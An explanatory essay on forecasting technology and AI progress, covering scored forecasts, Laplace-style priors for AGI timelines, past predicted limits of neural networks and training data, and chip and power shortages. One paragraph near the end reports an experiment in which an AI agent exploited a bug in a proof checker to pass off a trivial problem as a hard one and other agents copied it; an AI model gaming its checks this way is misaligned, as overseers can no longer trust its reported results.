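| Disposal of solidified high-level nuclear waste | 2009 | Social problems |
| Instrument able to measure parts per trillion | 2004 | Little need |
| Worldwide ISDN network (digital telephone lines) | 2004 | An alternative technology |

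Overall, technical problems were the most common reason topics went unrealised, and in medicine they accounted for more than 75% of cases. Cost was also a major reason in energy, transport, construction and space, and sometimes the main one. Alternative technologies were a more common reason in communications and electronics than in other fields.

The record looks worse for optimists than it should, because a forecast that names a method can fail even when people reach the goal another way. People got worldwide digital connections through the Internet instead of ISDN, so the forecast that named ISDN failed. Kahn and Wiener's prediction of cheap worldwide communication succeeded partly because it left the method open, suggesting only that it might use "satellites, lasers, and light pipes". Successes can also make the record look better than it should, since a forecast that extends a steady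 trend may come true without anyone having overcome a serious obstacle.

Forecasters also choose what to predict, and a cautious one can score well by predicting only easy things. Mullins used no forecasts that something would *not* happen by a given date, so her study cannot show how often sceptics are right. It also cannot show how often unpredicted technologies arrive. One technology in the Japanese record came close to arriving unpredicted. In the 1997 survey, experts expected scientists to clone livestock from ordinary body cells by 2015, but a Scottish team announced Dolly the sheep just after the experts answered.

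Vague wording also makes forecasts hard to score. The RAND survey predicted that armies would have a light, rocket-type weapon for individual soldiers by 1984. The bazooka had fitted that description since 1942, so Mullins's team recorded an error of 42 years, though they suspected they had misunderstood the forecast. Judges can disagree even about clearer forecasts. When Kott and Perconti's experts scored a prediction that tanks, guns or mortars would operate unmanned by 2020, most gave it full marks and one gave it none.

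In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) concluded that such studies teach little, partly because forecasters rarely say how confident they are. A 50% success rate is poor for someone who claimed 90% confidence but excellent for someone who claimed 50%. Mullins had to treat "will" and "likely" as the same prediction. Forecasters also have little reason to be careful if nobody plans to check their work. In 2020, Richard Klavans and Kevin Boyack named ten research communities they expected to grow exceptionally fast, and promised to score the list once they had data for 2021. *Sealed bets on emerging research topics* (2026) reports finding no sign that they had.

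Statistical models do give a probability for every forecast, so it is easy to check those probabilities against what happened. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (2026) tested models that estimate the chance of an advance in a given capability in a given year, using 2,393 predictions per model for the years 2005 to 2023. The simplest model used four facts about the history of the capability's best performance. Adding twenty facts about the products on sale made the forecasts less accurate in most years and the higher probabilities too high, so more information about a technology can make forecasts overconfident without improving them.

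### Turning a record of failure into a probability

Scored forecasts describe groups of technologies, but someone forecasting a single technology usually has only its own record, which is a series of failures until it succeeds. A rule devised by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace turns that record into a probability. It treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and assumes that every chance from 0 to 1 is equally plausible before the first trial.

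After *n* years without success, Laplace's rule puts the chance of another failure next year at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). If that year fails too, the chance of failure in the following year is (*n* + 2)/(*n* + 3), and so on. When the forecaster multiplies these fractions for *m* years, almost everything cancels and leaves (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1). The chance of success within *m* more years is therefore:

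*m* / (*n* + *m* + 1)

For a project that has failed for ten years, the chance of success in the next ten is 10/21, or 48%. After seventy years of failure, it is 10/81, or 12%. Gott's rule gives nearly the same answers because its denominators differ only by 1.

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, applied Laplace's rule to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as software able to do virtually any cognitive task as well and as cheaply as any human. By 2020, researchers had gone 64 years without building AGI, counting from the start of the field of AI in 1956. The rule gives a 20% chance that they succeed in the 16 years to 2036.

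Davidson thinks this figure is too high. When *n* is zero, the formula gives a project a 50% chance of success in its first year and a 91% chance in its first ten, which is absurd for anything ambitious. The answer also depends on the length of a trial, even when the project is the same. The chance of success in the first decade is 83% with two-year trials and 99% with one-month trials.

He fixes this by choosing a realistic chance of success for the first year. If that chance is 1/*N*, the simplest version of his method replaces the 1 in the formula with *N* − 1, so the chance of success within *m* more years becomes *m*/(*n* + *m* + *N* − 1). Laplace's rule is the case where *N* is 2.

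| Chance of success in the first year | Chance in the next ten years, after 10 years of failure | Chance in the next ten years, after 70 years of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 47.6% | 12.3% |
| 1/50 | 14.5% | 7.8% |
| 1/300 | 3.1% | 2.6% |

If a forecaster thought a goal was very hard from the start, seventy years of failure are only slightly more discouraging than ten, because the forecaster expected failure. Most of the pessimism then comes from the starting estimate, which can't be derived from the project's own record.

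Davidson's *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* uses comparable cases to make a starting estimate of the chance of AGI. He listed 11 ambitious goals that scientific fields had reached, which took a median of 75 years. He also used an AI Impacts study of well-known mathematical conjectures, which found that an unsolved one had about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in the next year. He put the chance of achieving AGI in the first year of work on it between 1/1000 and 1/100, with 1/300 as his best guess. That best guess gives a 4% chance of AGI by 2036. In a discussion of the report, he acknowledged that the list of 11 goals leaves out the many failed projects, a bias he tried to allow for.

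He also checked what the method would imply for other technologies. He estimated that scientists were trying to build about ten transformative technologies in 2020, and he expected fewer than 0.5 of them to arrive within a decade. If work on each had been under way for ten years, Laplace's rule would predict nearly five.

The starting date is arbitrary. Under Laplace's rule, the estimate for 2036 is 20% if counting starts in 1956, 43% if it starts in 2000, when computing power comparable to a brain's first became affordable, and 7% if it starts with the Industrial Revolution. The date matters much less when the first-year chance is low. If that chance is 1/300, moving the start from 1956 to 2000 raises the estimate only from 4.2% to 4.8%.

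Growth in effort matters more, because counting every year equally understates the chance of success when effort is rising and overstates it when effort is falling. If a field's yearly effort has long doubled every ten years and continues to, the next ten years will contain as much work as its whole history so far. Davidson therefore tried counting each fixed percentage increase in total research effort, or in the computing power used to train the largest systems, as a trial. His central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 rose from 4% to 8% with research effort and to 15% with computing power. Combining the approaches, and allowing for the possibility that AGI is impossible, he estimated about 8%, with a plausible range from 1% to 18%.

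A critic commenting on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines* objected that a "first trial" is not a clear-cut event and cannot have a sensible probability. The chance of success is also unlikely to stay constant if researchers must complete several steps in order, because early success is almost impossible. Davidson compared his method with models that assume sequential steps. Their estimates were much lower at first but came within a factor of two of his after a few decades, when all the steps might be nearly complete.

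Davidson's method deliberately ignores how close researchers are to the goal. He listed this as a weakness and thought it made his estimates for the next few years too high, because the AI systems of 2021 were far from AGI. AI has become far more capable since then, so the omission now probably makes his estimates too low.

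## Predicted limits of AI algorithms and training data

Since the 1960s, researchers have published technical reasons to think that AI would stall, including a few theorems. Enough time has passed for forecasters to check whether the older predicted limits held.

### The exclusive-or problem

In 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt presented the perceptron, a machine that learned to sort simple patterns. Its simplest form is one artificial neuron, which multiplies each input by an adjustable number called a weight, adds the results, and outputs 1 if the sum exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT proved that machines with a single layer of adjustable weights cannot do some very simple tasks, however long they train.

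The smallest example is exclusive-or, which means giving 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. With weights w₁ and w₂ and a threshold t, the neuron would have to meet four conditions:

- Inputs 0 and 0 must give 0, so 0 ≤ t.
- Inputs 1 and 0 must give 1, so w₁ > t.
- Inputs 0 and 1 must give 1, so w₂ > t.
- Inputs 1 and 1 must give 0, so w₁ + w₂ ≤ t.

Adding the middle two gives w₁ + w₂ > 2t. Since t cannot be negative, 2t is at least t, which contradicts the last condition.

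A network can detect when exactly one of its two inputs is 1 if it has a "hidden" layer of neurons between the inputs and the output. One hidden neuron fires if the inputs add up to more than 0.5, which means at least one of them is 1. Another fires if they add up to more than 1.5, which means both are. The output neuron subtracts the second signal from the first and fires if the result exceeds 0.5. Minsky and Papert knew that extra layers could do this, but the field lacked a good way to train them, because a wrong output does not show which hidden neuron caused the error. Minsky and Papert guessed that work on many-layered networks would prove "sterile", and invited others to confirm or reject the guess.

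Backpropagation calculates how much each neuron contributed to the network's error. It requires neurons that respond smoothly instead of switching at a sharp threshold, so that a small change in a weight makes a small change in the output. Suppose the output is 0.6 and the right answer is 1. The error is −0.4, and the slope of the usual response curve at that point is 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24, so the output neuron's error signal is −0.4 × 0.24, or −0.096. A hidden neuron that feeds the output through a weight of 2, and whose own slope is 0.25, gets an error signal of −0.096 × 2 × 0.25, or −0.048. The program then adjusts every weight slightly, in proportion to its neuron's error signal times the input it carried, and repeats this over many examples.

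The Finnish mathematician Seppo Linnainmaa published the calculation underlying backpropagation in 1970, and Paul Werbos proposed using it for neural networks in 1974. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made the method famous in 1986, 17 years after *Perceptrons*, and showed small networks learning exclusive-or. The solution was in print for most of those 17 years, but few AI researchers saw it.

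Research on neural networks shrank in the 1970s. People often blame Minsky and Papert's book *Perceptrons*, though funders already favoured programs that manipulated symbols by explicit rules, and the computers of the time could not have trained large networks. The book's theorems remain true, but Minsky and Papert, like Newcomb with the aeroplane, correctly analysed one design and guessed wrongly about others.

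### Deep networks and long sequences

Backpropagation also worked poorly in networks with many layers. The slope of the usual response curve is never more than 0.25, so with weights near 1 the error signal shrinks at least fourfold at every layer, and less than a millionth of it remains after ten layers. The earliest layers then hardly learn. Sepp Hochreiter, a student in Munich, analysed the problem in a 1991 thesis. It was just as severe for text, because the networks of the day read one word at a time and passed a summary forward, which amounts to one layer per word. They could not learn that a word on one page affected a word on the next.

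In 1997, Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published the LSTM, a network that partly solved the problem for sequences by carrying a running record forward largely unchanged. The problem took longer to solve in networks with many layers. Engineers found activation functions with steeper slopes and better starting weights, but in 2015 Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft found that a 56-layer network did worse than a 20-layer one, even on the training examples. This was odd, because the deeper network could in principle have copied the shallower one and passed the result through its extra layers unchanged.

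Their solution, the residual connection, adds each block's input to its output. A block that receives x outputs x + F(x), where F is the function the block has learned. The slope of this output is 1 + F′(x), so the error signal gets through even when F′ is close to zero. A block that isn't needed only has to learn F(x) = 0. With this change they trained a network of 152 layers and won the year's main image-recognition contest.

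In 2017 researchers at Google introduced the transformer, which compares every word in a passage directly with every other. A signal between two distant words travels one step instead of hundreds, and graphics processors can handle the whole passage at once. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the length, so a passage twice as long takes four times as many. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind report, mentions newer designs whose computation grows only in proportion to length.

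Counting from Hochreiter's thesis, the limit on depth lasted about 24 years and the limit on sequences 26, though a useful partial fix for sequences came after six. The field had far less money and computing power then, so these delays probably overstate how long a similar problem would last today.

### The data wall

Large language models learn mainly by predicting the next word, or part of a word, in text that people wrote. The data wall is the point at which developers run short of suitable human-made data for training larger models. The best-known estimates of when they will reach it are in *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022). The paper estimated the stock of high-quality text, such as books, scientific papers, news and filtered web pages, at about 9 trillion words, when the largest training set already had about 2 trillion. If training sets kept growing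 at the same rate, developers would almost certainly use up the high-quality text before 2027 and the lower-quality text between 2030 and 2050.

A 2024 revision gave a later date. By then, experiments had shown that carefully filtered web pages could train models as well as hand-picked sources, and that developers could reuse the same text several times with little loss. Villalobos and colleagues estimated the usable stock of text at about 400 trillion tokens and expected a single training run to need all of it between 2026 and 2032, most likely in 2028.

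A short calculation gives nearly the same date. Developers get the most from a fixed amount of computing when they train a model on about 20 tokens per weight, and training takes about 6 operations per weight per token. A model trained on D tokens should therefore have D/20 weights, and training it takes C = 6 × D × D/20 operations. This gives D = √(20C/6), so the data needed grows with the square root of computing. Genewein and colleagues put the growth of computing in the largest training runs at about four times a year, so the data needed doubles each year. Meta's Llama 3, released in 2024, was trained on 15 trillion tokens. Reaching 400 trillion takes between four and five doublings, or until about the end of 2028.

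Because of this annual doubling, finding more human text would also help little. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that private messages and closed social networks could bring the total to 3,000 trillion tokens, but that using them would seriously harm privacy and delay running out of text by only about a year and a half. Paying people to write would be worse. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

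The period covered by the 2022 forecast is nearly over. Outsiders can't check whether developers have used up the best text, because the leading companies no longer publish the size of their training sets. AI progress has not slowed, which is consistent with the 2024 conclusion of Villalobos and colleagues that developers would probably overcome the shortage. People who cite their dates as evidence that progress will soon halt usually omit that conclusion.

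### Ways round the shortage of human text

Models can produce text far faster than people can. OpenAI's alone were reportedly generating 100 billion words a day in 2024, or more than 36 trillion a year. But carelessly training on such text makes models worse. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed this in *Nature* in 2024 by training each new version of a small language model on the previous version's output. Rare material disappeared first, and after several rounds the text became repetitive nonsense.

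Sampling explains much of the loss. Suppose a phrase accounts for one in a million phrases in human text, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly generates a million phrases. The chance that the rare phrase never appears is 0.999999 to the power of a million, or about 37%. If it doesn't appear, neither the next model nor any later one can learn it.

The damage depends on discarding the human text. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when developers keep the original data and add each generation's output to it. In a simple mathematical model, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations if the data are replaced each time. If the data accumulate, the error never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, times its first value. Synthetic text is a useful supplement to human data, especially when developers filter it or use a strong model to write it.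 It can't replace human data, because the model that writes it learned from human text and can't add facts about the world that it never encountered.

Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks can reduce the need for human data. The developer gives a model problems whose answers a program can verify, such as sums with a known result or code that has to pass tests, and strengthens whatever reasoning led to correct answers. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training a model this way without any human-written solutions, and its accuracy on an American mathematics competition rose from 16% to 71%. The model had first learned from trillions of tokens of ordinary text, so it still depended on human data. Generated data has replaced human data completely only in closed domains with fixed rules. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself, given only the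 rules, and AlphaGeometry learned to solve olympiad geometry problems from computer-generated examples.

Developers can also let a model use more computing when it answers, for instance to work through intermediate steps or make many attempts. If a model solves a problem in 5% of its attempts, and a program can recognise a correct solution, the chance that at least one of fifty independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%. The extra computing makes better use of what the model has already learned. It does not itself supply data, but the successful attempts can become training examples for the next model, which then solves the problem more often. Genewein and colleagues compare this to AlphaZero's self-improvement, though they think today's models soon plateau as they are given more computing per answer.

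The methods have changed how developers use their computing power. According to Genewein and colleagues, the later stages of training, which often use synthetic problems, have over the past year begun to match and overtake the initial training on text as the part that uses the most computing. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, likewise found that gains came increasingly from techniques applied after initial training, although larger initial training still helped. They thought a shortage of data could still slow progress before 2030. If so, progress will probably slow first in work that no program can check, such as judging a business strategy or writing a good novel, because nothing can fully replace human examples in such work.

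### Claims that deep learning had hit a wall

Several prominent people have said that progress from making neural networks larger was running out. In the March 2022 essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, the psychologist Gary Marcus argued that size alone would not make networks reliable or truthful, and that they needed to be combined with programs that manipulate symbols. OpenAI released ChatGPT eight months later and the much stronger GPT-4 four months after that. In November 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and one of the chief advocates of scaling, told Reuters that the gains from enlarging initial training had levelled off. After GPT-5 disappointed many users in August 2025, the computer scientist Cal Newport asked in the *New Yorker* what would happen if AI did not get much better.

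The Epoch Capabilities Index, maintained by the research group Epoch AI, allows these claims to be tested on one scale. A single benchmark works poorly for this because models soon score close to 100%, and their scores no longer show which is more capable. Epoch AI instead estimates a difficulty for each benchmark and an ability for each model, choosing the values that best fit all the scores together. Two models tested on different benchmarks can then be compared through other models tested on both benchmarks.

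Epoch found in a September 2026 data insight that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, which covers the whole period after Sutskever's remark. *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026* reported a record of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, five points above the previous best and ahead of the trend. Epoch set the scale so that GPT-5 scores 150. The best score therefore rose 24 points in the 15 months after GPT-5, or about 19 a year, whereas it would have stayed flat if progress had hit a wall.

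Sutskever's claim was narrower than the headlines about it suggested, and later events are consistent with it. Developers found new sources of improvement in reinforcement learning and in having models compute more when answering. One would expect them to look for such sources if enlarging the initial training had begun to yield smaller gains. Marcus's forecast of a wall was wrong, since a developer who believed it in 2022 would have missed four years of rapid progress. He can point out, however, that leading systems now rely on code interpreters and proof checkers, which are symbolic programs of the kind he recommended.

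The index is biased in the optimists' favour because most benchmarks use tasks whose answers a program can mark, and reinforcement learning works best on such tasks. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues described AI abilities as "jagged", with leading systems answering expert science questions but still failing to count the objects in a picture or recover from simple mistakes in long tasks.

### How much better algorithms have become

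Some of this progress came from more efficient algorithms, which need less computing to reach a given level of AI performance. Estimates of the gain agree fairly well for language. Villalobos and colleagues cite 2.5 times a year (0.4 orders of magnitude), with a plausible range from 1.3 to 6.3 times. Cunningham and colleagues report that the computing needed to match the 2019 model GPT-2 at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 by 2026, also about 2.5 times a year. Genewein and colleagues quote about 3 times a year for recognising images and about 6 times for recent models measured across many benchmarks.

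If algorithms become 2.5 times more efficient each year, a task that needs a thousand chips today would need about ten in five years. Such gains could do much to offset a hardware shortage, if they continued when the hardware stopped growing. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues cast doubt on whether they would. They started from an estimate that training had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, then removed the main innovations one at a time from small models to measure each one's contribution. Together, these innovations explained a gain of less than a factor of 10, and others in the literature contributed a further factor of less than 10.

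Most of the missing gain came from the switch from LSTMs to transformers, whose advantage grows with size because the two improve at different rates as computing increases. If an old method needs C^1.2 units of computing to match what a new one does with C, the two are equal at C = 1, but the new method is about 16 times as efficient at a million units and about 250 times as efficient at a trillion. The increase from 16 to 250 comes from using more computing, with no change to the algorithm.

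Efficiency gains of this kind depend on the growth in chips and spending that they are supposed to replace. Analysts often multiply the two to get "effective compute", which Genewein and colleagues conservatively expect to grow tenfold a year, but the product overstates what algorithms would contribute if computing power stopped growing. Cunningham and colleagues note that algorithmic progress has historically depended on growing computing power. Genewein and colleagues attribute most of the gains to many small improvements, whereas Gundlach and colleagues find that one large change dominates. The disagreement matters for forecasting because small improvements are likely to keep arriving, but nobody can predict when another change as large as the transformer will come.

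### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Other limits come from the mathematical theory of how the time needed to solve a problem grows with its size. A standard example is 3-SAT, where the task is to determine whether n statements can each be set to true or false so that every condition on a list is met. Each condition requires at least one of three things to hold, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". Trying all the combinations takes 2ⁿ steps, so each added statement doubles the work.

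3-SAT belongs to NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. "Quickly" means in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n³. The P versus NP question is whether computers can also solve all of these problems quickly, and most experts think they can't. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed a stronger claim, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which holds that every method for 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero. Researchers then showed that many other problems are hard if ETH is true.

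The exponential time hypothesis (ETH) was unproven. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) published a note that Bill Gasarch, who writes the blog with Lance Fortnow, had written about two years earlier. In it he argued for ETH and two similar assumptions on the grounds that many people had tried and failed to find faster methods, and said he personally thought the assumptions were true. Fortnow had conceded in Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016) that nobody could be fully confident in such assumptions, but he thought a disproof was unlikely in the near future, a prediction that held for the next ten years.

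On 26 October 2026 OpenAI published a proof, found by its AI and checked by computer, that the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) is false. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the new algorithm takes time of about 2 to the power of n log log n/√(log n), up to a constant factor in the exponent. The fraction multiplying n shrinks towards zero, which is enough to refute the hypothesis, but very slowly. Ignoring the constant, it is still 0.66 when n is 2¹⁰⁰. An internal Claude model had found a separate refutation, which Anthropic published as *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). Two researchers posted simpler proofs within days, and by late November there was an elementary one, according to Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026).

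The result has no practical use so far. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm tries every choice unless the problem has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. Anthropic's refutation of Gasarch's other two assumptions is similar. One of them concerned finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero. For a list of n numbers, the usual method takes about n² steps and the new method takes n^1.9992. Even if each step takes the same time, the new method becomes twice as fast only when the list has 2^1250 numbers.

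AI has also shown some limits to be real. Of the four unproved assumptions that Gasarch tallied, the Unique Games Conjecture turned out to be true. In November both companies proved that VP ≠ VNP, which means that no short sequence of additions and multiplications can compute certain polynomials. Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) calls this a central algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. According to Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026), OpenAI showed in October how to multiply two n-by-n tables of numbers in roughly n^2.25 steps, down from n^2.37. In November it proved that no method using only arithmetic can do better. Gasarch had never considered that anyone might prove this.

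These successes came from a much larger number of attempts. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) reports that OpenAI's October release solved 372 major open problems, but that its AI had solved under 10% of the problems it was given, leaving more than 3,000 unsolved. P versus NP is still open, and the Oxford researcher Varun Kanade says that it will need new mathematical methods (quoted in a Chinese news report by 张, *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, 2026).

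### Whether human-level AI is computationally intractable

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), Iris van Rooij and colleagues use computational complexity theory to argue that nobody will build human-like AI from examples of human behaviour in any practical amount of time. They imagine an engineer with perfect tools and as many examples as she wants, who looks for a program of limited size that behaves appropriately more often than chance would. They prove that no efficient method can always find such a program, even when one exists, unless a standard assumption about NP is false.

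The refutation of ETH does not affect their theorem, which assumes only that no efficient method, even one that uses random choices, solves every problem in NP. The new algorithm for 3-SAT is faster than people thought possible, but its running time still grows faster than any fixed power of n, and it brings no improvement for many other NP problems. Fortnow's examples are the travelling salesman problem and finding numbers in a list that add up to a given total. The refutation does remove the support for more exact claims that some task must take exponential time. Those claims may still be true, but researchers now have to argue for them in another way.

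The theorem may not apply to AI. In a 2024 reply, Michael Guerzhoy objected that its proof makes an unjustified assumption about the examples. The proof shows that a method must fail on some conceivable pattern of behaviour, but the difficult patterns may be nothing like what people do. Real behaviour is highly structured, and engineers choose networks that happen to learn such structure well. A proof that P ≠ NP would not solve this problem, because it too would concern the hardest cases.

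The existence of human brains shows that a suitable machine is possible, but it doesn't refute van Rooij and colleagues, whose argument is about how long it takes to find one by learning from data. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce brains.

Genewein and colleagues point out that finding a good approximation often takes little computation. No computer will ever play provably perfect chess, because there are too many possible games, yet programs beat every human player. Genewein and colleagues want theorems about problems that have no good approximations, and the Unique Games Conjecture supplies some. Suppose a planner has to put guards at the fewest junctions that will cover every road. A simple method never uses more than twice the minimum, and now that the conjecture is proved, guaranteeing a noticeably better ratio is known to be as hard as solving any problem in NP.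 But a guarantee has to cover every possible map, and a planner working on one ordinary city may do much better. Such a mathematical limit is therefore little help in predicting when an AI system will match people at work that people themselves do imperfectly.

### Limits that still stand

Today's models mostly stop learning when their training ends, so they start each new task with the same weights, whereas a new employee gets better at the job every week. Developers can't simply keep training a model on new experience, because changing its weights to store new material also disrupts what they already store. Psychologists described this "catastrophic forgetting" in 1989, so the limit has lasted longer than any of those that have been overcome.

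People work around models' lack of continual learning by giving them notes and searchable records, and by letting them read much longer documents. This is enough for many jobs, but looking up what it did last month doesn't make a model more skilled. Genewein and colleagues class continual learning as a large open problem that many researchers are trying to solve within the current approach. They can't say whether solving it will require a new approach.

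Their report also raises a possible limit that nobody has yet tested properly. Current models learn from concepts that people have already formed, and they may be unable to form new ones from raw observation. The report calls it highly improbable that a model trained only on what people knew before Newton could arrive at general relativity. The proofs of late 2026 count against the idea that AI only repeats what people know. They are weaker evidence that AI can form new concepts, because mathematicians had already stated the problems.

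The most serious remaining limit may be the difficulty of judging work that is beyond human ability. Reinforcement learning needs a way to tell good answers from bad ones. In mathematics, a proof checker does this however difficult the proof, but no such program exists for a long-term economic policy or a theory of consciousness. Human judges also become less reliable as the work gets harder to follow. Genewein and colleagues warn that AI improvement could stall or go wrong for this reason.

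Automatic checkers can fail when AI systems try hard enough to pass them. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which a group of AI agents tried to prove increasingly difficult conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and others soon copied it. Some agents reported the cheating and organised a boycott, but they had no way to stop it. Developers hope to use AI systems as judges in a similar role, and would then need a way to find out when the judges are wrong.

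## Chips, memory and electricity for AI under shortage

Developers can copy a better algorithm in seconds, but somebody has to manufacture the chips and supply the electricity to run it. By late 2026 demand for both had outrun supply. In November the International Energy Agency (IEA) projected that the world's data centres would use about 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030 (Kitson, *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*, 2026), about twice what they used in 2025. According to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (November 2026), the agency expects slow grid connections and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment to limit growth.

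Shortages are a more immediate problem than money. According to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the largest technology companies' capital investment exceeded $400 billion in 2025 and was likely to rise by 75% in 2026. Yet the agency's central projection for 2030 has barely changed since April 2025, because it thinks the shortages make faster growth unlikely before then. It sees more room for growth after 2030, when investment in new factories should have eased some of the shortages.

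### Electricity

The world can generate enough electricity for AI, as data centres will account for only about 3% of global demand in 2030. But developers soon want a great deal of power in a few places. Morales (2026) reports in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* that 93 large AI sites have a projected capacity of about 50 gigawatts, roughly what Great Britain needs. In Texas, northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland, planned projects far exceed what the grids can now support, and companies will not build all of them. More than 2,500 gigawatts of projects worldwide are waiting for grid connections, including renewable power and storage as well as data centres, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030*.

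Equipment shortages lengthen the wait. *The IEA Weighs in*, by currentclimatedp, gives lead times of two to three years for transformers, which change the voltage of a supply, and five years for gas turbines. Orders for turbines rose 70% in 2025. Manufacturers are enlarging existing factories but building few new ones, because orders might collapse before a new factory pays for itself. That happened to turbine makers after a boom around 2000.

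Some developers avoid the queue for a grid connection by generating electricity on site, mostly with gas. Generators break down and need maintenance, and an AI data centre's demand can swing by more than half its capacity within a second. The IEA calculates that a site therefore needs 30% to 70% more generating capacity than its demand. Developers who build on-site plants must also compete for the same scarce turbines. They had proposed 70 gigawatts of on-site power but were building only 5.6, according to currentclimatedp, and the IEA expects on-site gas to supply 15 to 27 gigawatts by 2030. The turbine shortage has attracted new suppliers, such as Boom Supersonic with its jet engine.

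Developers accept these costs because idle computers cost even more. Suppose a one-gigawatt data centre costs $40 billion and lasts five years. If it stands finished for a year without a connection, its owner wastes $8 billion.

By the same arithmetic, a cheaper workaround is for new data centres to cut their power use when supply is tight. Most grids have spare capacity except at a few peak times. Researchers at Duke University estimated in 2025 that American grids could take on 76 gigawatts of new demand if the new users cut their yearly consumption by 0.25% at those times. For the imaginary data centre, that would waste about $20 million a year. The IEA estimates that flexible connections and better grid technology could let up to 1,600 gigawatts of waiting projects connect in the near term. Utilities and regulators would have to change their rules first, so this obstacle is partly a matter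 of choice.

A company can also spread one training run over several sites. Each site trains its own copy of the model on different examples, and the sites regularly exchange their changes to the weights. For a model with a trillion weights stored in two bytes each, an exchange means sending 16 trillion bits. That takes 1.6 seconds over a link that carries 10 trillion bits a second, but nearly three minutes over a link a hundred times slower. In 2023 Google DeepMind researchers showed with small models that sites could take 500 training steps between exchanges and lose little accuracy, which cuts the traffic 500-fold. OpenAI has said it trained GPT-4.5 across several data centres. In October 2025 Epoch AI sketched a 10-gigawatt training run across about two dozen sites and estimated that spreading it out would add little to its cost or length.

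Bengio and colleagues judged that 10-gigawatt training runs, with 100,000 times as much computing as was used to train GPT-4, would be technically feasible by 2030 if investment continues. At their growth rate of five times a year, computing per run would grow about 78,000-fold (5⁷) in the seven years after GPT-4's release in 2023, which is close to that figure. The IEA projects that the world's data centres will draw an average of 114 gigawatts in 2030, so one such run would take about 9% of that power while it lasted. A single run can therefore grow much faster than the total electricity supply, but this leaves less electricity for everything else.

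More efficient chips and software have also let AI companies do far more with each unit of electricity, without reducing the amount they want. The IEA finds that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. Yet AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025, because people used AI more and gave it heavier work. A task that involves long reasoning or many steps can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text reply.

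### Packaging

An AI processor needs its high-bandwidth memory right beside it, and joining the two requires specialised packaging lines, most of which belong to TSMC. In 2023, the capacity of these lines limited deliveries of Nvidia's AI chips more than the supply of processors did. TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, said in September that the company could meet about 80% of its customers' needs and that the shortage should ease in a year and a half.

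TSMC then more than doubled its packaging capacity in 2024 and planned to double it again in 2025. To save time, it bought a closed display factory in Taiwan for about $530 million instead of building a new one, and it sent some of the work to other packaging companies. In November 2026, more than three years after Liu's remark, packaging was still on the IEA's list of shortages. TSMC had expanded well beyond what it needed to end the 2023 shortage, but its customers' orders had grown as well. A customer who correctly predicted that supply would rise would still have been wrong to plan on the shortage ending in early 2025.

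### Memory

The shortage of high-bandwidth memory is more recent. It developed over about six months, and the IEA expects it to last until at least the end of 2027. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all of this memory. They can convert lines that make ordinary memory, but Micron says that high-bandwidth memory takes about three times as much silicon for each bit, so each bit gained means about three bits of ordinary memory lost. Buyers of phones and laptops have therefore paid for part of the AI boom, since ordinary memory became much more expensive from late 2025.

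New memory factories take years to build. Micron announced a plant in Idaho in 2022, and in December 2025 it expected the first wafers in mid-2027. Memory makers lost billions of dollars when prices collapsed in 2023, so they have reason to be careful about adding capacity unless the shortage is likely to outlast construction.

Engineers are also trying to reduce AI's demands on memory. To generate each token of a reply, a chip has to read from memory every weight the model uses for that token. If those weights fill 100 gigabytes and the memory delivers 8,000 gigabytes a second, the chip can generate at most 80 tokens a second for one user, however fast it calculates. Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 shrinks the 100 gigabytes to 25 and raises the limit to 320 tokens a second, with some loss of precision. Serving many users at once also helps, because the chip can read a weight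 once and use it for all of them.

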